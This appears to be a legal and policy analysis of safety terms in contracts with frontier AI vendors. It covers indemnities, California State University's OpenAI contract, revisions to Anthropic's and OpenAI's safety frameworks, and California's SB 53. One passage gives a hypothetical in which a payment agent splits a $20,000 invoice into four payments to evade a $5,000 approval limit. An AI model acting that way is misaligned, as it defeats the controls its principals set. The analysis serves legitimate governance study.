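OpenAI doesn't define appropriate oversight, so a customer may learn that its oversight was inadequate only after something goes wrong. Spot checks might be enough for an agent that sorts incoming mail, but an agent that pays suppliers probably needs a person to approve large payments. The customer could ask OpenAI to agree in the order form that a particular arrangement is appropriate, such as human approval of every payment above $5,000 and a weekly review of the rest. It could also ask OpenAI to disclose known failures, so that the customer can design oversight to catch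 them.

### The copyright indemnity as a safety lever

OpenAI's promise to cover copyright claims over outputs has a safety condition. Under sections 1(a) and 3(b) of the service terms, a customer loses this protection if it or its users switched off, ignored or failed to use a relevant safeguard that OpenAI supplies, such as a content filter or a citation tool. Suppose a publisher sues a marketing agency because text the agency generated closely follows one of the publisher's books. If an agency employee had switched off a filter meant to catch copied passages, OpenAI could refuse to pay for the agency's defence and any damages.

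This gives OpenAI influence over customers it isn't watching. The agency's lawyers have a reason to keep the filter on and to keep records proving that it was on. OpenAI can decline to pay when the customer asks for help, so it doesn't need to detect a violation or sue anyone.

The condition applies only to "relevant" features, which probably means relevant to the infringement claim, so an agency that had disabled a filter on weapons advice would still have its indemnity against the publisher. But OpenAI doesn't have to show that the missing filter would have prevented the infringement. Section K.3 of Anthropic's terms is more lenient. A customer who breaches the agreement, for instance by bypassing a safeguard, loses its indemnity only to the extent that the claim arises from the breach.

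A customer could likewise make something the vendor values depend on the vendor's own safeguards. For example, under such a term the customer would owe each monthly instalment of a minimum commitment only if the vendor had kept a listed set of safeguards running that month. The vendor would then have money at stake every month, and the customer wouldn't have to prove any loss. Vendors would no doubt want a short list and an exception for brief outages.

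### The customer's indemnity to the vendor

Customers also indemnify vendors. Under section K.2, an Anthropic customer must defend Anthropic against outsiders' claims related to the customer's inputs, or to use of the service that violates the usage policy, and must pay any resulting judgment. The liability cap doesn't apply to this obligation. Suppose a lender that pays Anthropic $500,000 a year lets Claude reject loan applications with no human review. If the rejected applicants sue Anthropic for discrimination and win $8 million, the lender owes the full $8 million.

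If the lender instead followed every rule and the applicants sued it over a bias in the model, Anthropic's indemnity wouldn't help, because it covers only intellectual property claims. The part of K.2 about inputs is also worth narrowing. It is clearly aimed at customers who upload data they have no right to use, but since every output responds to some input, Anthropic could argue that it covers almost any claim about an output.

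K.3 would strengthen a safety term because it releases each party from indemnifying the other to the extent that a claim arises from the other's breach of the agreement. Suppose Anthropic promised a customer that it would test whether a new model could help with cyberattacks, then skipped the test. If one of the customer's users broke into a hospital's network with the model's help and the hospital sued Anthropic, the customer could refuse to indemnify Anthropic to the extent that the claim arose from the skipped test. Because the indemnity has no cap, this release could be worth far more to the customer than damages for the breach.

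### Which side is better placed to prevent harm

The table lists the main safety duties by clause. The OpenAI entries combine the May 2025 agreement with the current service terms and usage policies.

| Subject | The customer's duty | The vendor's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying the law | Anthropic D.1; OpenAI 3.3 | Anthropic D.1 |
| Following a written policy | The usage policy: Anthropic D.2; OpenAI 3.3 | The Security Measures: OpenAI 5.1 |
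| Checking outputs | Anthropic D.3 | None |
| Human oversight | Both usage policies; OpenAI service terms 14(b) | None |
| Giving notice | A compromised account: Anthropic D.5; unauthorised access: OpenAI 3.1 | A suspension: Anthropic I.3; reduced functionality: OpenAI 2.3 |
| Answering questions | Anthropic D.2 | A yearly security audit report from OpenAI, on request |
| Covering outsiders' claims | Inputs and policy violations: Anthropic K.2 | Intellectual property only: Anthropic K.1; OpenAI service terms 1(a) and 3(b) |

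The wording is also stricter for customers than for Anthropic. Customers "must implement" the controls for high-risk uses, while the company writes in its *Voluntary commitments* that it "may employ" techniques such as regular evaluations for catastrophic risks.

Vendors have good reasons to bind customers. A lender knows who its applicants are, can have a trained person review each refusal, and decides whether an agent can access its bank account. Anthropic can do none of this, but it can see patterns that no single customer could. Its October announcement described state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Anthropic then gathered its scattered rules on deception into one section that applies to everyone. This kind of response would be harder if each customer negotiated its own usage policy.

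These reasons don't apply to faults in the model, which the customer can't inspect or repair. Anthropic bars customers from reverse engineering its services, and OpenAI bars them from circumventing its safeguards to try to extract its models' protected reasoning. Suppose a company tells an agent never to pay more than $5,000 without approval, and the agent splits a $20,000 invoice into four payments. Under section 14, the company is still responsible for the payments, even though it set a sensible limit and may have had no way to predict that the agent would evade it.

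A fairer clause would leave customers responsible for the access and instructions they give an agent, and make the vendor responsible when the agent exceeds clear written limits. Vendors would object that customers often write ambiguous instructions, and that a malicious email or web page can mislead an agent. To address this, the clause could first require the customer to produce its instructions and logs, and then require the vendor to show that something other than the model caused the failure. OpenAI is better able to investigate the cause than a customer who can't see the model's full reasoning.

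## What signed agreements and surveys show about negotiation

Buyers negotiate with frontier AI vendors, mostly over data, security, price and legal compliance. None of the signed agreements, contract data or practitioners' accounts discussed below shows a buyer obtaining a term about catastrophic risk, such as a promise to test each model for dangerous capabilities before release.

Most signed contracts are confidential. US securities law requires listed companies to file some important contracts, but it generally exempts ordinary business contracts unless the company depends heavily on them. A bank's contract for ChatGPT would usually be exempt. Companies can also black out sensitive passages in the contracts they file. Public bodies often have to release their contracts on request. The agreements compared here are all between OpenAI and public bodies, so they are weak evidence of how Anthropic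 or Google negotiates.

### California State University's contract

On January 17, 2025, OpenAI and the California State University system (CSU) signed a contract for the education version of ChatGPT. CSU agreed to pay $1.92 million for 40,000 users over the first six months and $15 million for 500,000 users over the following year. It did not put the contract out to bid, according to Michigan Public's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026).

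The contract follows an OpenAI template that, judging by its version number, dates from November 2024. The closest published standard texts are OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 and its services agreement of May 2025. If a clause appears in neither, CSU probably negotiated it, though the template may have differed from both. The table compares CSU's contract with the May 2025 text and the version OpenAI offers US government buyers.

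| Subject | Standard agreement, May 2025 | CSU, January 2025 | US government, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the contract | OpenAI can update it, often by posting | No power to update, and click-through terms are void | Material updates need both signatures |
| Reduced functionality | Five business days to give notice of leaving | A minimum set of features, and a right to leave with a refund | No material reduction without the government's consent |
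| Weaker security | Five business days from the update to leave | 60 days' warning, and five business days from the warning to leave with a refund | Five business days from learning of the update to leave |
| OpenAI's liability for breach of confidentiality | Twelve months' fees | No cap | Twelve months' fees |
| Disputes | Arbitration | Courts in San Francisco | Government disputes procedure |
| Claims by outsiders over the customer's use | Customer indemnifies OpenAI | Customer indemnifies OpenAI only as far as the law permits | No customer indemnity |

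CSU closed several gaps in the standard agreement. Its contract has no counterpart to section 16.13, so CSU doesn't have to watch OpenAI's website for new terms. It also gets advance notice of any cut in security. Because the contract has no arbitration clause, CSU could ask a judge for an urgent order without first spending 60 days in informal talks.

CSU also gained some control over OpenAI's security practices. Once a year it can require OpenAI to revise its information security plan, subject to CSU's approval, and OpenAI must change its procedures to meet CSU's security requirements "as they exist from time to time". CSU can therefore change requirements that bind OpenAI, much as a vendor can change a usage policy that binds its customers.

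Under its agreement with CSU, OpenAI must report any unauthorised use or disclosure of university data within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The report must cover what happened, when, which data it involved, who was responsible and what OpenAI is doing about it. OpenAI must also reimburse CSU in full for the investigation, legal fees, regulators' fines and a year of credit monitoring for the people affected. CSU got the 72-hour deadline by negotiation, as its February 2024 data processing addendum required notice of a personal data breach only "without undue delay". The same limit later appeared in one of OpenAI's own forms, the addendum in the 2026 government version.

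The order-of-precedence clause is a serious weakness. It ranks OpenAI's service terms first, followed by the main agreement and the policies. The order form ranks first in the standard agreement but last here, so the other documents would override any conflicting safety term placed in it. CSU could argue that the service terms have no force because section 2.1 voids all "Terms of Service". But section 18.1 makes OpenAI's policies part of the contract, and the definition of those policies includes the service terms. A buyer should check the ranking in its own draft before deciding where to put a clause.

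### Clauses that protect outsiders

CSU's contract contains several promises that benefit people who aren't party to it. OpenAI certifies that nobody used forced labour, sweatshop labour or abusive child labour to produce anything it supplies under the contract. It agrees to give state officials reasonable access to its records, employees and premises so they can check this. It also promises not to discriminate unlawfully against employees or job applicants, and lets CSU and California's Civil Rights Department inspect its books and facilities on at least 24 hours' notice.

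The accessibility clause is the closest match to the demand for outside evaluators. OpenAI warrants that independent auditors test its products for accessibility to disabled people, and agrees to share the results. If an audit shows that the service would put CSU in breach of its own accessibility duties, OpenAI has 90 days to fix the problem. CSU decides, "in its reasonable discretion", whether the fix is good enough, and may end the agreement if it isn't. A buyer could use the same structure for audits of dangerous capabilities.

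However, the clause describes CSU's exit as termination "for convenience", which would make any unpaid minimum commitment due at once, as in the standard agreement. A safety version should therefore include a refund and cancel the remaining commitment. Another clause in the same contract lets CSU leave and recover the unused part of its fees if it reasonably believes that OpenAI's data processing endangers the university's immunity from lawsuits and OpenAI can't resolve the concern within 60 days.

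The clause on gifts has an even stronger remedy. OpenAI warrants that it gave no CSU employee a gift to win the contract. If that is untrue, CSU may terminate, and OpenAI must cover any loss CSU suffers in buying a replacement on the open market. The clause includes no cure period, and CSU doesn't have to show that the gift made the service worse. In a safety version, OpenAI would warrant that it had run the tests in its safety framework before releasing any model it supplied, with the same consequences if it hadn't. The customer wouldn't have to prove that a skipped test had caused it a loss.

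CSU can also leave the contract when neither side is at fault. If the state legislature doesn't fund the contract in a later year, OpenAI must end the service and release CSU from any further obligation. A company could ask for the same release if, for example, thieves stole the model's weights.

OpenAI probably accepted these clauses because they were a condition of selling to CSU. Several cite California statutes, and many call OpenAI "Contractor", while the rest of the agreement mostly calls it "OpenAI". The insurance section also provides for pollution cover in case the work involves asbestos. These details suggest that CSU's purchasing staff pasted the clauses in from a standard form. But the negotiation wasn't entirely one-sided. The contract marks clauses on recycled content and notice to labour organisations as "intentionally omitted", and CSU may audit OpenAI's security only "to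 the extent required by applicable law".

Private companies can't rely on state procurement law, but many have standard supplier terms on bribery and labour conditions. A safety term might be easier to obtain as part of those terms than as a special request, because the purchasing department would include it by default and someone would have to argue for removing it.

### Other universities and the federal government

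The University of California, a separate system from CSU, made an agreement with OpenAI in June 2024. The University of California's *OpenAI* (2024) lists the agreement's benefits, including confidentiality for prompts and responses, enterprise-level security and a promise to meet an accessibility standard within twelve months. The list contains no safety term. The page names 28 people on the project team, most of them IT managers, security specialists and procurement staff. A team like that will naturally concentrate on data and access, and would consider the models' wider risks only if someone asked it to.

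Universities have also won lower prices. UC Davis' *New ChatGPT Edu Agreement Offers Expanded Features, Lower Cost, New Terms* announced a cut from $240 to $144 per user per year, along with daily usage limits. CSU paid $30 per user in the second phase of its contract, although full-featured accounts cost another $66. CSU has since renewed for three years at $13 million a year, Michigan Public reports. According to a CSU statement in LAist, a Los Angeles news outlet, the new price per subscriber was lower than before and "substantially lower" than any other vendor's offer.

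A renewal like this is a good time to ask for a safety term, because the buyer has offers from competitors and the vendor has a large account to lose. CSU also had an earlier chance to ask, since the first page of its original contract committed both sides to work in good faith for 60 days after signing on any further terms CSU needed. Other buyers could ask for a similar period if they have to sign before their risk staff finish reviewing the deal.

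The federal government has obtained tighter control over changes to the service. The 2026 version bars OpenAI from materially reducing the services without an authorised official's consent. This could delay or prevent the withdrawal of a model that OpenAI found to be dangerous, because withdrawing it might count as a material reduction, and OpenAI's right to suspend access might not cover a fault in the model. A private buyer who copies this clause should make an exception for withdrawals on safety grounds.

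The same package includes an addendum for FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services. Agencies that build their own applications on OpenAI's models in this environment must moderate what users do and notify OpenAI if they detect "notable spikes" in severe abuse. None of these agreements requires OpenAI to give customers similar warnings about misuse. A buyer could ask for notice in both directions, and OpenAI would find it hard to object that spikes in abuse can't be defined, since the addendum already requires agencies to report them.

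A tailored agreement can also leave the buyer worse off on some points. An earlier government agreement from OpenAI dropped the company's standard right to suspend or terminate for repeated or material policy violations, but it also dropped the exception that kept indemnities outside the liability cap. OpenAI would have covered the full cost of a copyright claim against a customer under its 2023 business terms, whereas the general cap of twelve months' fees appears to apply under the government agreement. The drafters removed the exception for both sides, probably because the government couldn't give OpenAI an uncapped indemnity.

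### Whether the five demands appear

None of these agreements requires OpenAI to follow its safety framework. CSU must receive notice of incidents, but only those involving its data. Auditors may examine OpenAI's security and accessibility, but no clause lets an evaluator test a model for dangerous capabilities. The clauses on changes protect features and security, so a model could become more likely to help with a cyberattack without triggering any of them. CSU can end its contract in several ways, but none depends on a safety failure.

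CSU's warranty of professional service is the only clause that might cover how OpenAI develops its models. OpenAI promises to perform the services "in accordance with prevailing industry standards", a phrase missing from the 2023 and 2025 standard texts. If every major developer tested new models for dangerous capabilities before release and OpenAI stopped doing so, CSU could argue that OpenAI had fallen below the industry standard. OpenAI would reply that the warranty covers how it performs the service for CSU, not how it develops models. OpenAI probably has the stronger argument. The standard would also fall if the whole industry became less careful.

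The signed contracts don't show whether these buyers asked for safety terms and failed to get them or never asked, so the absence of such terms doesn't prove that OpenAI refuses them. CSU probably never asked, because its standard clauses cover subjects that California law and university policy already addressed, and it signed before California passed SB 53.

OpenAI has accepted intrusive inspections, but it would probably resist a safety framework clause much harder. Opening its employment records to a civil rights agency takes some staff time, while a clause that lets a customer leave over a skipped test could affect when OpenAI releases its most important products.

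Private buyers may also have safety terms in contracts that nobody has published. Banks are the most likely to have them, since regulators require some banks to obtain audit and exit rights. A survey asking in-house lawyers which terms they requested and which ones the vendor struck out would help to separate these possibilities. For now, the published agreements give buyers no precedent to show a vendor, but they also aren't evidence that such terms are unworkable.

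### TermScout's contract data

TermScout, a company that sells contract certification, has data on a wider range of vendors. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* uses this data to compare AI vendors' contracts with those for software as a service (SaaS, software that customers rent online). CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal informatics, published the undated article.

| What the contract does | AI vendors | Comparison group |
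|---|---|---|
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Indemnifies the customer against outsiders' intellectual property claims | 33% | Not given |
| Warrants that the product complies with its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Commits the vendor to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Gives the vendor more rights over data than the service needs | 92% | 63% |

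The share of vendors that promise compliance with the documentation is 17%, and the same share promise compliance with the law. Neither promise concerns a safety framework. Saying that 17% of vendors give "compliance warranties" is therefore ambiguous unless the kind of compliance is specified.

Mack describes the AI contracts as "a sampling" and doesn't say how many there were. The "thousands" of agreements she mentions are IT services agreements on TermScout's platform, and the AI contracts may be a small part of them. All the AI percentages could come from as few as 24 contracts, in which case each 17% figure would represent four contracts. Without the sample size, readers can't tell whether the gap between 88% and 81% reflects a real difference.

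The data also cover AI vendors in general, and frontier vendors look different. OpenAI's standard agreement contains both the documentation warranty and the intellectual property indemnity, each of which appears in only a minority of the sample. OpenAI also promises not to use customers' content to improve its services unless they agree, whereas 92% of the sample claimed broad data rights. A buyer negotiating with OpenAI would learn more from OpenAI's own contracts than from these averages.

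TermScout's *Evaluating AI Contract Terms When Standards Don't Exist* explains that the company leaves AI clauses out of its favourability ratings because the market has no settled benchmark for them. Its separate AI certification checks whether vendors have addressed subjects such as security and the disclosure of changes or incidents, but doesn't rate how favourable the terms are. A certificate alone therefore wouldn't tell a buyer whether the vendor had promised to report an incident within a day or a month.

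### What practitioners report

Lawyers see contracts that never become public, but they have an interest in presenting negotiation as worthwhile. Morgan Lewis' *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* reports that sophisticated buyers are pushing for performance warranties, governance and audit rights, and liability tied to results. The firm, which advises both buyers and vendors, adds that vendors resist some of these terms but that bargaining is slowly shifting where AI performs critical tasks. The firm gives no counts and names no vendors. The warranties it describes cover accuracy and performance, so they would protect a bank from bad loan decisions but not the public from a model that helped someone make a weapon.

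ThoughtRiver's *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (2026) covers any supplier that uses AI, from consultants to manufacturers. It describes disclosure, audit rights and incident notices as clauses that are becoming standard, and accuracy warranties and liability for false outputs as still in dispute. The guide includes no data to support this claim about the market, and ThoughtRiver sells contract-review software, so it benefits when contracts become more complicated.

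The guide's proposed compromises still indicate where suppliers tend to object. The buyer's opening draft allows audits of models, training data and decision-making processes. The compromise allows one audit a year, limited to data use, training restrictions and security, and excludes the model's architecture and training data sources unless there is evidence of a breach. Under those limits, an evaluator could confirm that the supplier hadn't trained on the customer's files, but couldn't test the model's capabilities.

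The incident clause is closer to a safety term. ThoughtRiver suggests 24 hours' notice of a security breach, 48 to 72 hours for a materially inaccurate output, and five business days for a regulatory investigation related to the supplier's AI systems. The last could cover events that don't involve the customer. If California investigated a developer for ignoring its own safety framework, the developer would have to tell a customer with this clause within about a week. A buyer could ask a frontier vendor for the same notice, and the vendor couldn't object that the trigger was vague, since it would know when a regulator had opened an investigation.

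These accounts are about buyers with some bargaining power. Evan Harris, TermScout's technology chief, and the lawyer David Tollen reviewed leading model vendors' published terms in a 2024 article for Legal Evolution. They thought vendors with waiting lists and too few chips would be very unlikely to negotiate standard terms with small customers, though a customer who signed a custom agreement might get different terms. Tollen disclosed that some of the companies were his clients. Their reasoning also suggests that a larger buyer should ask for concessions when a vendor is seeking a multi-year commitment, as Anthropic reportedly is. The vendor then needs the buyer's signature and may give something in return, whereas a vendor short of computing capacity has little reason to make concessions for one more customer.

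## Writing Anthropic's published safety framework into a contract

A buyer who wants Anthropic to promise to follow its safety framework can base the clause on the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic first published in September 2023. The policy lists capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping people with basic scientific training to make biological weapons, and describes what Anthropic will do about them. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, was the seventh revision since the start of 2025, so a clause that refers to the policy has to allow for changes during the contract.

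### What the current version promises

Anthropic's 21-page *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains few firm promises for its length. Anthropic will publish a Risk Report, which describes the dangers its models pose and the safeguards in place, every three to six months. When it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it will publish a separate analysis. It will also keep a channel for staff to report violations, and commission an outside party to check about once a year whether it followed its own procedures.

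Other passages are less binding. Anthropic describes the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public plan for improving its safeguards, as "not hard commitments". The company also recommends standards for the whole industry but writes that it can't commit to following them unilaterally. A clause that only required Anthropic to comply with the policy would therefore oblige it mainly to publish and review documents.

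A buyer would do better to copy the passages that matter into the order form. For models that could help make known types of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its current protections, which include filters on dangerous requests and controls against theft of the model. It says the details may change but the measures will stay at least as robust. In a footnote, Anthropic describes this part of the policy as an overview of commitments made elsewhere, so merely referring to it in a contract might not bind Anthropic to much.

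Some passages also need editing. Anthropic promises to keep its practices in line with the safeguards in its Risk Reports, or to track and report noteworthy deviations. It could therefore drop a safeguard, report the change, and still comply. The buyer could strike out the reporting option, or keep it and treat such a report as grounds for ending the contract.

### What the revisions changed

Anthropic (2026) publicly lists the policy's versions and summarizes most changes. OpenAI and Google have revised their frameworks less often. The latest version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) appears to be the second, dated April 15, 2025. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on April 17, 2026. The table gives the main changes.

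| Revision | Added or tightened | Weakened or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | A threshold for models that could greatly help a state of moderate means develop weapons | The promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | Categories for models that could copy themselves or hide their abilities | Specific tests of persuasion, and the rule against releasing models above "medium" risk |
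| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Nothing | Protection of model weights against sophisticated insiders |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Risk Reports and the Roadmap | The promise to reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever competitors do |
| Google 3.1, April 2026 | Earlier tracking of some risks, and stronger security against misuse | No major cut reported |
| Anthropic 3.2, April 2026 | Power for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, to request outside reviews | Nothing |
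| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | Disclosure of every redaction in a public Risk Report | Access to unredacted reports for all staff with regular clearance (now at least 200 employees) |

Anthropic made the largest change to its policy in February 2026. It had previously committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, regardless of what other developers did. It now promises to delay a highly capable model only in limited circumstances. One is that Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Another is that it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can show they have contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic has not yet done the same. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether these conditions hold. A customer would know even less, so these promises would make poor contract terms.

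OpenAI's 2025 revision also made its commitments depend partly on competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI also stopped testing specifically for persuasion, where its recent models had reached medium risk. Fortune reported that OpenAI would instead restrict political uses through its terms of service and monitor for violations. In effect, this moved part of OpenAI's response to the risk from its own safety framework to terms that bind its customers.

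The wording of OpenAI's framework would cause problems even without further revisions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, says the new version explains more clearly than its predecessor how tests and safeguards fit together. But the critique also says that the sections on safeguards generally don't state how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, which leaves little to hold the company to. A buyer would have to add a standard, such as a minimum share of dangerous requests that the filters must block in a named test.

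Google's latest revision, by contrast, mostly strengthened its framework. Under *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company now begins a proportionate assessment before a model reaches a critical level of capability, and has raised its security standard to cover insider threats. A buyer whose contract fixed the previous version would have no right to these improvements.

### Why vendors want to keep revising

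Anthropic argues that testing methods become outdated quickly. When it rewrote the policy in October 2024, it stopped asking its board to approve tests in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often. It also began running full evaluations every six months instead of every three, because it found that the shorter interval led teams to test often but less thoroughly. By 2026 it had concluded that specific lists of controls for future models were "overly rigid".

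The February 2026 rewrite rests on a different argument, about competition. Anthropic reasons that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, accepted part of this argument. It considered honesty about constraints better than commitments that a company won't follow, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

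In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that during the policy's first year it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that none of its lapses posed more than minimal risk. If a contract had incorporated the original policy's detailed commitments, each lapse could have been a breach. The three-day delay would hardly be material, but omitting the techniques might be, because testing that doesn't draw out a model's full abilities can make it look safer than it is.

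Customers know about these lapses only because Anthropic disclosed them. If every disclosure let customers end the contract, Anthropic would have a reason to disclose less. A safety term could excuse minor lapses that the vendor discloses promptly, and let customers end the contract only for failures that the vendor hides or that affect a release.

A contract can let the vendor revise its framework and let the customer leave if a revision weakens its protections too much. There are strong reasons to revise tests, but they don't justify holding a customer to three years of payments after the vendor removes the protections the customer signed up for.

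### Fixed, moving and floor clauses

Suppose a buyer signed a three-year order form with Anthropic on January 15, 2026, when version 2.2 of the framework was in force. A fixed clause would name that version and attach a copy. Anthropic would owe the buyer that version's commitment on safeguards until January 2029, although it withdrew the commitment for everyone else in February 2026. The buyer would have no contractual right to the Risk Reports, which didn't exist when it signed.

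Anthropic would have good reason to refuse. It can't train a model under one policy for this buyer and another for everyone else, so a single customer's contract could hold up a release. Customers who signed in different months would also be entitled to different versions of the policy. The buyer would find it harder to prove a breach too, because Anthropic's staff would presumably stop producing reports against a policy they no longer used.

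A moving clause would require Anthropic to follow the policy "as amended from time to time". Under such a clause, a buyer would have gained the Risk Reports and lost the commitment on safeguards on the same day in February 2026. Anthropic would not have been in breach, and the buyer would have had no right to end the contract. The buyer might also have had no warning, because the policy lets Anthropic publish a new version on the day it takes effect, after its board has approved the change in consultation with the Trust. A moving clause still has some value, since Anthropic would be in breach if it ignored the policy without first amending it.

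With a floor clause, the buyer accepts amendments but keeps a minimum set of protections. It might read: "Anthropic will comply with its Responsible Scaling Policy as amended. If an amendment, including a change to a definition or threshold, materially reduces a protection listed in Schedule A, Anthropic will give 30 days' notice, and Customer may terminate within 90 days with a refund and no further minimum commitment." OpenAI has accepted a stricter floor for its copyright indemnity for outputs. Section 13.1 of its May 2025 agreement bars it from materially reducing that indemnity without the customer's written consent.

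The results would depend on what Schedule A listed. If it included protection of model weights against insiders, a buyer who signed before version 2.2 could have left because of that version. Anthropic justified the change by arguing that few employees could steal a model and that the threats in question didn't depend much on theft. A buyer who found this convincing could stay. The February 2026 rewrite would have let buyers leave under almost any sensible floor, but Anthropic's decision in version 2.1 to stop defining tests a level ahead probably wouldn't have.

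The reference to definitions and thresholds matters because a vendor can narrow a promise without changing the sentence that contains it. Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a Risk Report covering a "highly capable" model is heavily redacted. A model meets that definition if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated the field's progress. Version 3.4 clarified that Anthropic won't count the second threshold as crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The wording of the review promise is unchanged, but the promise now clearly excludes that case.

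The buyer also needs a rule on how to interpret the policy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, makes the "judgment calls" on what it means. The clause should give those decisions to the arbitrator instead and require the more protective reading where the policy is unclear. Because Anthropic alone drafted the policy, the clause should also override section M.6 of Anthropic's terms, which treats neither party as the drafter.

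The same officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, so a large buyer can ask that the officer look at its proposed clause. The officer may be more receptive to it than a sales team would be.

### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, places its framework duties on a "large frontier developer". This is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

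Such a developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a specified kind. The developer may amend the framework, but must publish any material change and a justification for it within 30 days. The legal duty therefore works like a contract clause that applies to the current version of the framework. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws.

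Only California's Attorney General may sue for the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 averaged about $1 million every sixteen minutes. If a single customer used a contractual right to cancel a $3 million commitment, the vendor could lose more than the maximum penalty for one violation.

The first public accusation under the law was against OpenAI. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk in cybersecurity as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it was. The watchdog read the framework as requiring extra protection against misbehaviour by any model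 in that category.

OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, which this model couldn't do. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the model's safety report. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute measures. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, saw no ambiguity in the wording. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

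A customer with a framework clause would have had trouble acting on this accusation, because it couldn't see the internal tests and an official finding might take years or never come. The customer would have been in a stronger position if its contract had included the rule that the more protective reading of the framework prevails until the vendor amends the text. The safety report wouldn't then have settled the matter, because OpenAI published it with the model and left the framework unchanged.

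### Whether a violation of SB 53 breaches Anthropic's contracts

If SB 53 is one of the laws that section D.1 of Anthropic's terms requires the company to follow, a violation would breach Anthropic's contract with every customer on those terms, including customers who negotiated nothing. This legal reasoning is untested, and a buyer would need a lawyer's opinion before acting on it.

The argument is most convincing for duties triggered by a release. A large developer must publish a transparency report, including summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The law defines deploying as making a model available to a third party, which is close to the ordinary meaning of providing a service. A customer can also easily tell when a report is missing.

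D.1 is harder to apply to the Responsible Scaling Policy. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and said the older policy would remain voluntary. OpenAI (2026) made a similar division in May 2026, when it published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with SB 53 and European rules but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

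A customer could argue that SB 53 also covers the voluntary policy, because the law defines a framework by its content: documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic would answer that the law requires compliance with the framework a developer publishes to meet its legal duty, and that the voluntary policy states that it does not use the statutory definition of catastrophic risk. Anthropic probably has the better argument, so a framework clause should name both documents.

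Even the voluntary policy has some legal backing. SB 53 forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. If an officer signs a certificate for a customer confirming compliance with the voluntary policy, that certificate is therefore more valuable than it first appears, because a false one could violate the law.

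Anthropic could object that the legislature left enforcement to the Attorney General and that customers can't get around this by suing for breach of contract. The US Supreme Court accepted a related objection in *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011). Drug makers' standard agreements with the federal government repeated price limits set by statute. The Court held that a county clinic operator couldn't sue under those agreements, because the statute gave it no right to sue and the agreements merely restated the statute.

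Unlike the county, which was an outsider, an Anthropic customer is a party to the contract and would be claiming its own right to terminate. SB 53 reserves only the civil penalty for the Attorney General and states that its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". The objection therefore looks weaker here, but an arbitrator could still accept it.

Even a successful argument would often achieve little. A customer on the online terms can leave at any time, so a breach matters mainly to a customer with a minimum commitment. Anthropic would also have thirty days to cure the breach, and could do so by publishing the missing report. The law is also narrow. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that it didn't cover a hacking incident involving OpenAI. Federal law overrides it, so Congress could remove the duty the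 argument depends on.

An express clause avoids most of these problems. The order form could state that SB 53 applies to the provision of the services, that a violation is a material breach, and that the listed duties continue as contract terms if the law lapses. An OpenAI customer would need the whole clause because it has no D.1 to rely on.

### Remedies when the buyer has lost nothing

If Anthropic skips a promised test and no accident follows, the customer can recover only nominal damages, a token sum that California law allows for a breach that causes no appreciable harm. If an accident follows, most of the losses may fall on people outside the contract, and OpenAI's agreement bars such people from suing under it.

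Anthropic's terms contain no such exclusion. In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), California's supreme court held that an outsider can enforce a contract only if, among other things, benefiting the outsider was a motivating purpose of the parties. A safety term written to protect the public might meet that test, so Anthropic would probably insist on barring outsiders from enforcing the term before signing it. The buyer could agree without weakening its own remedies, but the public would then depend entirely on the buyer to enforce the term.

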